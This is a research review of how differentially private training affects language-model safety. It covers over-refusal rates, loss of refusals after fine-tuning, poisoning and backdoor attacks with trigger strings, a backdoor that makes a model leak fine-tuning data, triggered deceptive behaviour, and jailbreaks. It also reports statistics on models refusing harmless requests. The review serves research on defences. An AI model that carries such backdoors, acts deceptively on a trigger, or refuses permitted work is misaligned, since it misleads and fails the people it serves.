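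Researchers disagree about how closely a model's compliance with harmful requests is linked to its refusal of harmless ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 models in which the safer ones also refused more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between harmful compliance and over-refusal in 21 models. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, while harmful compliance varied much less and was near zero for several models, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Either way, a developer can't confidently infer one rate from the other, and a private model that complies with fewer harmful requests may be refusing more requests of every kind.

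Results from ordinary safety training, in which a model learns from harmful prompts paired with refusals, give some reason to expect over-refusal after private safety training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), ordinary safety training led Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to resist over 90% of harmful prompts, but it also raised their refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful to above 20%. In a smaller Qwen model, over-refusal appeared early in fine-tuning.

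Private training could leave a model at that early stage, where it has learned to refuse prompts that mention a weapon but has not learned to answer a museum curator who asks how a musket works. If DP-SGD misses such rare exceptions, the private model should refuse more harmless requests than a non-private model that complies with harmful ones equally often. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

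### Ordinary fine-tuning already weakens refusals

Many developers who use DP will start with a chatbot that has already had safety training and fine-tune it on private data. Even without DP, fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data contains nothing harmful.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) measured the damage to safety after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues safety-trained a Llama 2 model themselves, then fine-tuned it on either Alpaca or SAMSum, a dataset of chat summaries also used in studies of private fine-tuning.

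| Source | Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 0.8% | 20.2% |
| *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* | Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 3.3% | 32.3% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 3.3% | 29.7% |

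The two studies trained and tested their models differently, so the rows don't show which model is safer, but both studies found a change in the same direction. Hsiung and colleagues also found that refusals usually survived better when the safety training data was less similar to the later fine-tuning data.

The amount by which fine-tuning weakens refusal varies between runs that differ only in random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds each. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case, but in the most extreme example, a Llama model's rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Researchers who compare one private run with one non-private run could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of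 privacy.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and its compliance with harmful requests rose far less. The damage seems to come mainly from the new content or style, and much less from fine-tuning itself.

How safe a model appears also depends on what is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared two tests, one of whether models complied with requests and one of whether their answers were harmful. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the results often moved in opposite directions, with compliance rising over five passes through the fine-tuning data while harmfulness fell. The paper suggests that small models write less coherent answers, which affects the judges' scores. Models trained with privacy protections also tend to be weaker, so one might look safer only because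 its instructions for a crime are incoherent.

### Would clipping and noise help?

The studies of stereotypes suggest that private fine-tuning changes a model less than ordinary fine-tuning does. A safety-trained chatbot might therefore keep more of its refusals if it is fine-tuned privately.

This protection would come from the model learning less, so it would shrink as the private model got better at its task. The damage from harmless fine-tuning seems to come from features that thousands of records share, such as an unfamiliar style, and DP barely hides those. DP should help more against a few deliberately harmful records, because it limits the influence of each one.

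Noise could also damage refusals directly. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Gemma with DP-SGD lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 70%, 10% and 30%. If noise can erase general knowledge from earlier training, it can presumably erase safety training too. But private LoRA training caused almost no forgetting in other experiments, so the size of the effect must depend heavily on the settings.

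Noise can also reduce harmful output by making a model worse overall. *Panacea* (2025) added Gaussian noise directly to a model's weights after fine-tuning it on partly harmful data. As the noise increased, the model wrote fewer harmful answers, but its accuracy on the fine-tuning task also fell significantly. This is only an analogy for DP-SGD, which adds noise throughout training and lets later updates correct for it.

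A rough calculation suggests that the effect of private training on refusals depends heavily on the learning rate. When noise dominates, AdamW moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step, in a random direction. Over the 2,500 or so updates in Jiang and colleagues' DP-SGD run, that adds up to a shift of about 0.000025 per weight. The weakest noise in *Panacea* had an intensity of 0.001, which is 40 times as large if intensity means standard deviation. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher than Jiang's, which would shift each weight by about 0.0025 over the same number of steps. A private run with a low learning rate may therefore preserve refusals because it hardly changes the model, while a run that changes the model enough to learn its task could disturb them.

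Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, a common remedy for lost refusals, may work less well under DP. When Hsiung and colleagues made 3% of the data safety examples, the share of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 2.7% after fine-tuning on SAMSum, and from 32.3% to 21.7% after Alpaca. At that rate, a private batch of 64 would contain only about two safety examples, and the majority could outweigh them as it did the rare digit in the group fairness experiment.

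Developers can probably avoid this problem when the safety examples are public. They could alternate private updates on the sensitive data with ordinary updates, without clipping or noise, on the safety data. The privacy guarantee for the sensitive records would stay the same.

### Models that withhold personal information

Some developers train models to decline requests for personal information, which limits leakage without changing what the model has memorized. This training could cause over-refusal, since a model that learns to decline questions about people might also decline to say when a senator took office or to help a user write to their own landlord.

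No published study appears to have measured the over-refusal that results from training models to withhold personal information. General benchmarks touch on it. *OR-Bench* quotes a test prompt that asks for Harry Potter's criminal history, which looks like an invasion of privacy but is about a fictional character. A proper test would need many such prompts about fictional characters, public figures and the user's own details, and would compare the same model before and after the training.

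### How large a refusal test must be

Small safety benchmarks can easily miss a change that matters. Suppose a non-private model complies with 5% of harmful requests and its private counterpart with 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.05\times0.95+0.08\times0.92\bigr]}{(0.08-0.05)^2}\approx 1{,}060$$

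prompts per model. SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 basic prompts. With that many, the chance of detecting the rise is about 44%, and the private model's rate would have to reach roughly 10% before the chance rose to 80%. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed, if they tend to fail on the same ones. Over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts, with its own calculation.

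Testing each model on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If runs of the same recipe varied with a standard deviation of three percentage points, detecting a three-point rise would take about 16 private and 16 non-private runs. Researchers would also need a run with clipping but no noise, and the model's scores before fine-tuning. They should compare private and non-private models at similar task performance, because a model that has learned almost nothing from its fine-tuning data will usually keep its old refusals.

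## Poisoning and adversarial robustness experiments

In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants training records that teach the model something its developer doesn't want. Some of these attacks create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Differential privacy may help because it limits how much any one record, including a planted one, can change the trained model.

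### How the guarantee weakens for groups of records

Start with a clean dataset D₀ and add planted records one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Each dataset differs from the one before by a single record, so if δ is zero, the definition of differential privacy applies at every step:

$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_{k-1})\in S]\le\dots\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S].$$

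A budget of ε for one record is therefore a budget of kε for k records, a rule called group privacy. To apply it to a backdoor, let S be the set of models that give the attacker's answer to an input with the trigger. Suppose a model trained on clean data would do so 1% of the time. At ε = 1, the limits are:

| Planted records | Factor e^k | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
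| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 6 | 403 | 99.8% |
| 67 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | practically 100% |

With six records, 403 times 1% is more than 100%, so the 99.8% figure comes from applying the same rule to the chance that the attack fails.

A positive δ weakens the limit further. *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) gives the extra term as δ(e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, no limit remains for 13 or more records. More exact accounting gives a tighter limit, but it still weakens as the number of records grows. For a mechanism that adds Gaussian noise with the same ε and δ, the Gaussian differential privacy parameter μ is about 0.27, and k records multiply it by k. This lowers the ceiling for six records to about 24%, but the ceiling for 15 records is 95%.

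Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to derive the minimum number of records an attacker must plant. They score how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal, with zero meaning that the attack succeeded perfectly. If δ is zero, k planted records can shrink the expected score by a factor of at most e^{kε}, so an attacker who wants to shrink it by a factor of τ needs at least (1/ε) ln τ records. A thousandfold reduction takes at least seven records at ε = 1 and 70 at ε = 0.1. Their own attacks on two simple kinds of private learner worked once they could alter enough records, but were less effective than the theory allows.

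Protection against poisoning also depends on the privacy unit. If the guarantee covers whole users, everything an attacker contributes from one account counts as a single record, though the attacker can add records by opening more accounts. Web text isn't divided by user, so at VaultGemma's ε of 2, three planted sequences are enough to reach the factor of 403, even if one attacker planted them all.

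### A backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present software for testing how a defence against one risk affects other risks. The 2026 version of their paper includes a backdoor test on Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They inserted a short meaningless string into some of the 67,349 training reviews and gave those reviews the label the attacker wanted. Attack success is the share of test reviews containing the string to which the model assigned this label. The figures are averages over five runs.

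| Planted records | Attack success, no privacy | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor with 67 planted records, roughly halved its success with 673, and gave no useful protection with 3,367. Compared with a non-private model trained on clean data, which was 95.8% accurate, private training lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1. The stricter budget lowered accuracy by four to six points more than the looser one but added little protection.

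The suppression at 67 records is far stronger than the formal guarantee certifies. At ε = 1 the guarantee sets no meaningful limit on the effect of 67 records, and at ε = 8 it allows even one record to multiply the odds by up to 2,981. Waheed and colleagues altered existing reviews, and if the guarantee covers only additions and removals, each alteration counts as two changes, which weakens the limit further. A different attack with 67 records could succeed every time without violating the guarantee.

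Waheed and colleagues say that their results follow the group-privacy bound, and protection does fade as planted records accumulate, which fits the bound's general shape. But the bound should stop guaranteeing meaningful protection at ε = 8 with an eighth as many planted records as at ε = 1, and in the experiment protection faded at about the same number of records under both budgets. Something other than the formal bound must explain most of the effect.

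Researchers can also use the bound to infer a minimum ε from an attack's success. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, planted data to test whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its analysis guarantees. If k planted records raise the probability of some outcome from p to q, then with a negligible δ the true ε must be at least ln(q/p)/k. If the 673 records raised attack success from 1% to 50%, that would prove only that ε is at least 0.006, so even a successful backdoor does not show that the privacy guarantee failed.

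The success rates near 2% may make private training look slightly more robust than it is. If the triggered reviews all came from the class the attacker wanted to mislabel, as is usual, a model with 90% accuracy could mislabel more than 2% of them through ordinary mistakes alone. The private model probably leaned toward the correct label for these reviews, which would lower the measured success rate whether or not the backdoor was present. Testing a private model trained on clean data on the same triggered reviews would show how large this effect is.

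An ordinary filter did better against large numbers of planted records. Waheed and colleagues tested ONION, which uses a language model to find and delete words that look out of place. It kept attack success between about 7% and 8% whether the attacker planted six records or 3,367, and lowered accuracy by about two points. But ONION, unlike DP-SGD, has to recognize the trigger, which it could do here because a meaningless string is conspicuous. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, cites triggers based on writing style that get past such defences.

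### Clipping, noise and limited influence

Waheed and colleagues compared full DP-SGD with non-private training, so their experiment can't separate the effect of clipping from that of noise. Earlier work suggests that much of the effect comes from clipping. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that planted records tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, because they conflict with the rest of the data. Clipping removes the extra influence of these longer gradients, as it does for examples from small groups.

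In one test, Hong and colleagues retrained a simple classifier of shopping records after planting one record designed to make it misclassify a chosen target. Clipping alone cut the attack's success from 47% to 9%. When the attacker could add several records, clipping left success above 94%, although the average number needed rose from about one to more than five. Adding substantial noise brought success down to 7%, but the classifier lost about three-quarters of its accuracy. Neither clipping nor noise helped against a strong attack meant to lower overall accuracy.

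Noise did contribute in an early test on text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, planted a trigger phrase in less than 0.5% of the training data and trained BERT with each part of DP-SGD separately and together. They subtracted the model's ordinary errors from the attack's success rate:

| Task | Clipping only | Noise only | Both |
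|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% |
| Types of question | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% |

Accuracy barely changed on the first two tasks. On the third, it was 87.4% with both clipping and noise, and 92.8% with clipping alone. The noise multipliers were between 0.005 and 0.1, far too low for a meaningful privacy guarantee, and Xu and colleagues don't report ε. Their results are evidence that DP-SGD's clipping and noise defend against poisoning, but not that privacy itself does.

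Image experiments gave similar results. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) found that DP-SGD at ε = 1 stopped a backdoor when the attacker had altered no more than 10% of one class, but it reduced accuracy by about 10%. Protection weakened as that share grew, and it varied with the optimizer, learning rate and clipping threshold. PATE, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by voting, gave the best results. It worked best with the noise switched off, when it offers no differential privacy, so the protection came from limiting each record's influence.

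Razmi and colleagues also tested methods that hide only the labels of training images. One of them stopped the backdoor at ε = 2 with 89.5% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for DP-SGD and 91.2% for ordinary training. Preference privacy is a similar guarantee, so it might weaken an attack that plants false preferences, but these image results don't show that it would.

Private pretraining may offer some protection during later, ordinary fine-tuning. When Hong and colleagues retrained a private version of their shopping classifier without DP, an attack using a single planted record succeeded 17% of the time instead of 47%. This protection may not extend to language models, since VaultGemma, which was pretrained privately, still memorized repeated secrets during ordinary fine-tuning.

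### When private models do worse

Oprea and Jagielski reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of a target image. Their vulnerability score is based on the defended model's loss on that image. The score is 0 if the loss matches that of an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 if it matches that of an ordinary model trained on the poisoned data. The median score was 9 at ε = 2, 17 at ε = 1 and 27 at ε = 0.5.

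Oprea and Jagielski's private method adds noise to the training objective and doesn't clip gradients, so the result doesn't apply directly to DP-SGD. Their vulnerability score also counts damage from privacy noise, even when the planted records contribute little. They defend this choice by arguing that a wrong answer is equally wrong whatever caused it. They found that the images most affected by poisoning were also the ones private models most often got wrong.

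Group privacy limits how much planted records can change a private model. This score compares the private model with an ordinary one on the target, and group privacy doesn't guarantee that the private model will do better. By this score, DP-SGD clearly helped in the Llama experiment when there were 67 planted records. With 3,367, it lowered accuracy and gave no protection from the backdoor.

Clipping without noise had mixed results in Oprea and Jagielski's tests. At three of the four thresholds they tried, it reduced vulnerability in 45% to 60% of cases.

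### From film reviews to a general assistant

A sentiment classifier is convenient for studying backdoors because it has only two possible answers and the researchers know which records were planted. The Llama experiment shows that private fine-tuning can stop a fairly large language model from learning one kind of backdoor, a link between a rare string and a label, while the model still performs its main task.

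The task also favours private training. Llama could probably recognize a positive review before fine-tuning, so it needed to learn little from the clean records, but it had to learn the backdoor from scratch. An assistant often has to learn useful things that appear in few records. In Liu and colleagues' tests of synthetic text, private training at ε = 10 lost most of the facts that about 200 records supported. DP-SGD cannot distinguish 67 malicious records from 67 records that correctly describe a rare drug reaction, so a developer who relies on it to block poisoning should expect it to weaken the learning of rare facts too.

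Hidden behaviour in an assistant can also be much broader than a wrong label. Granziol cites research on models that act deceptively only when a trigger appears, and a study in which changing as few as 15 samples implanted a backdoor in a language model. The trigger might be a topic or a situation, and the behaviour might be slightly worse advice. A tester who doesn't know what to look for can't measure how often the attack succeeds. The film-review results can't show whether DP-SGD would suppress such behaviour, or how many records would overcome the protection.

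Some unwanted behaviour comes from patterns shared across a whole dataset. Fraser and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code led it to misbehave on unrelated requests. DP barely hides a pattern that widespread. Its guarantee also doesn't cover unplanned behaviour that training happened to reward.

Private fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee that the starting model is free of backdoors. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker put a backdoor into Llama 3.1 8B that made it reveal the data a developer later used to fine-tune it. DP-SGD sharply reduced this leakage, even at ε = 50 and 100, but made the model much less useful. DP-SGD protected the new data by limiting what the model memorized. A backdoor that made the model write harmful text wouldn't depend on memorizing the new data, so there is less reason to expect private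 fine-tuning to disable it.

### Altered inputs

Robustness also concerns attacks on a finished model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to cause a wrong answer, for instance by altering pixels in a way that people don't notice. Differentially private training, such as DP-SGD, limits how much any one training example can affect the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will stay the same when an input changes slightly. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) applies the same mathematics to the pixels of a test image. This limits how much small changes to the image can affect a prediction, but it doesn't protect the training data.

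Early studies of image classifiers disagreed about whether private training makes models more robust to attack. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) showed that DP-SGD changes the shape of class boundaries and found settings in which private models seemed to resist attacks better. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) tested private models on handwritten digits with two network designs. With one design, every private model was easier to fool than the non-private model under a gradient-based attack, while some private models with the other design appeared more robust.

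Boenisch and colleagues attribute at least part of that apparent robustness to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although the model is still easy to fool. With heavy noise and a high clipping threshold, additional attack steps eventually stopped increasing the attack's success, a typical sign of gradient masking. They therefore also used an attack that needs no gradients, and concluded that private models tend to be less robust than non-private ones.

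*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) disputes that private training generally makes models less robust. In its experiments, some private image models were more robust than ordinary ones, and any model more accurate than these was less robust. Training with clipping but no noise could also match or exceed the robustness of ordinary training. The effect of private training on robustness to altered images therefore depends heavily on the training settings.

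A recent theoretical paper explains how noise could do harm. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, study a small image classifier and show that DP noise makes it slightly sensitive to irrelevant parts of the input. Each sensitivity is tiny, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. After T updates, the additional error under attack is proportional to

$$\sqrt{T}\,d\,\sigma_n,$$

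where d is the dimension of the input and σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise in each update. With σ_n fixed, four times as many updates double this error. The theory covers a two-layer network that separates two classes, and nobody has shown that a language model with billions of parameters behaves the same way when an attacker rewords a prompt.

### Shifted data

Unfamiliar data may also reach a model without any attacker, for instance when one hospital uses a model trained by another. Xu and Chen show that public pretraining helps private fine-tuning less as the features of the public and private datasets diverge. Marek and colleagues similarly found a larger gap between private and non-private language models on text unlike the pretraining data.

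That shift is between pretraining and fine-tuning, whereas the hospitals face one between fine-tuning and use, for which the evidence on language models is weaker. Private LoRA training on chat summaries barely changed Pythia's loss on other kinds of text, but those texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning task. A more useful test would fine-tune private and non-private models on one hospital's notes and compare how much accuracy each loses at another hospital. The private model might do better if it has learned fewer patterns specific to the first hospital, or worse if it has failed to learn about conditions that are rare there but common at the second.

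### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a safety-trained model do something it would normally refuse. No published study appears to have compared how often they succeed against privately and non-privately trained language models. In theory, private fine-tuning may preserve earlier safety training because it changes the model less, but the noise it adds may also create new weaknesses.

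Such a comparison would need a matched non-private model fine-tuned on the same data, since the format of the data can affect safety. Fraser and colleagues cite a study in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics reduced safety the most. Gradient masking could also make a private model look safer than it is if the test uses only jailbreaks that rely on the private model's gradients. Boenisch and colleagues found that images altered to fool non-private models often fooled private ones too, so researchers should also try jailbreaks developed on the non-private model.

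Developers may be able to preserve a model's refusals without using more of the privacy budget. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions associated with safety, then adjusts fine-tuning updates that stray too far from them. SafeLoRA needs only the model's weights, so a developer could apply it after private fine-tuning and keep the same privacy guarantee. It is an open question whether SafeLoRA would work on updates with as much noise as private training adds.
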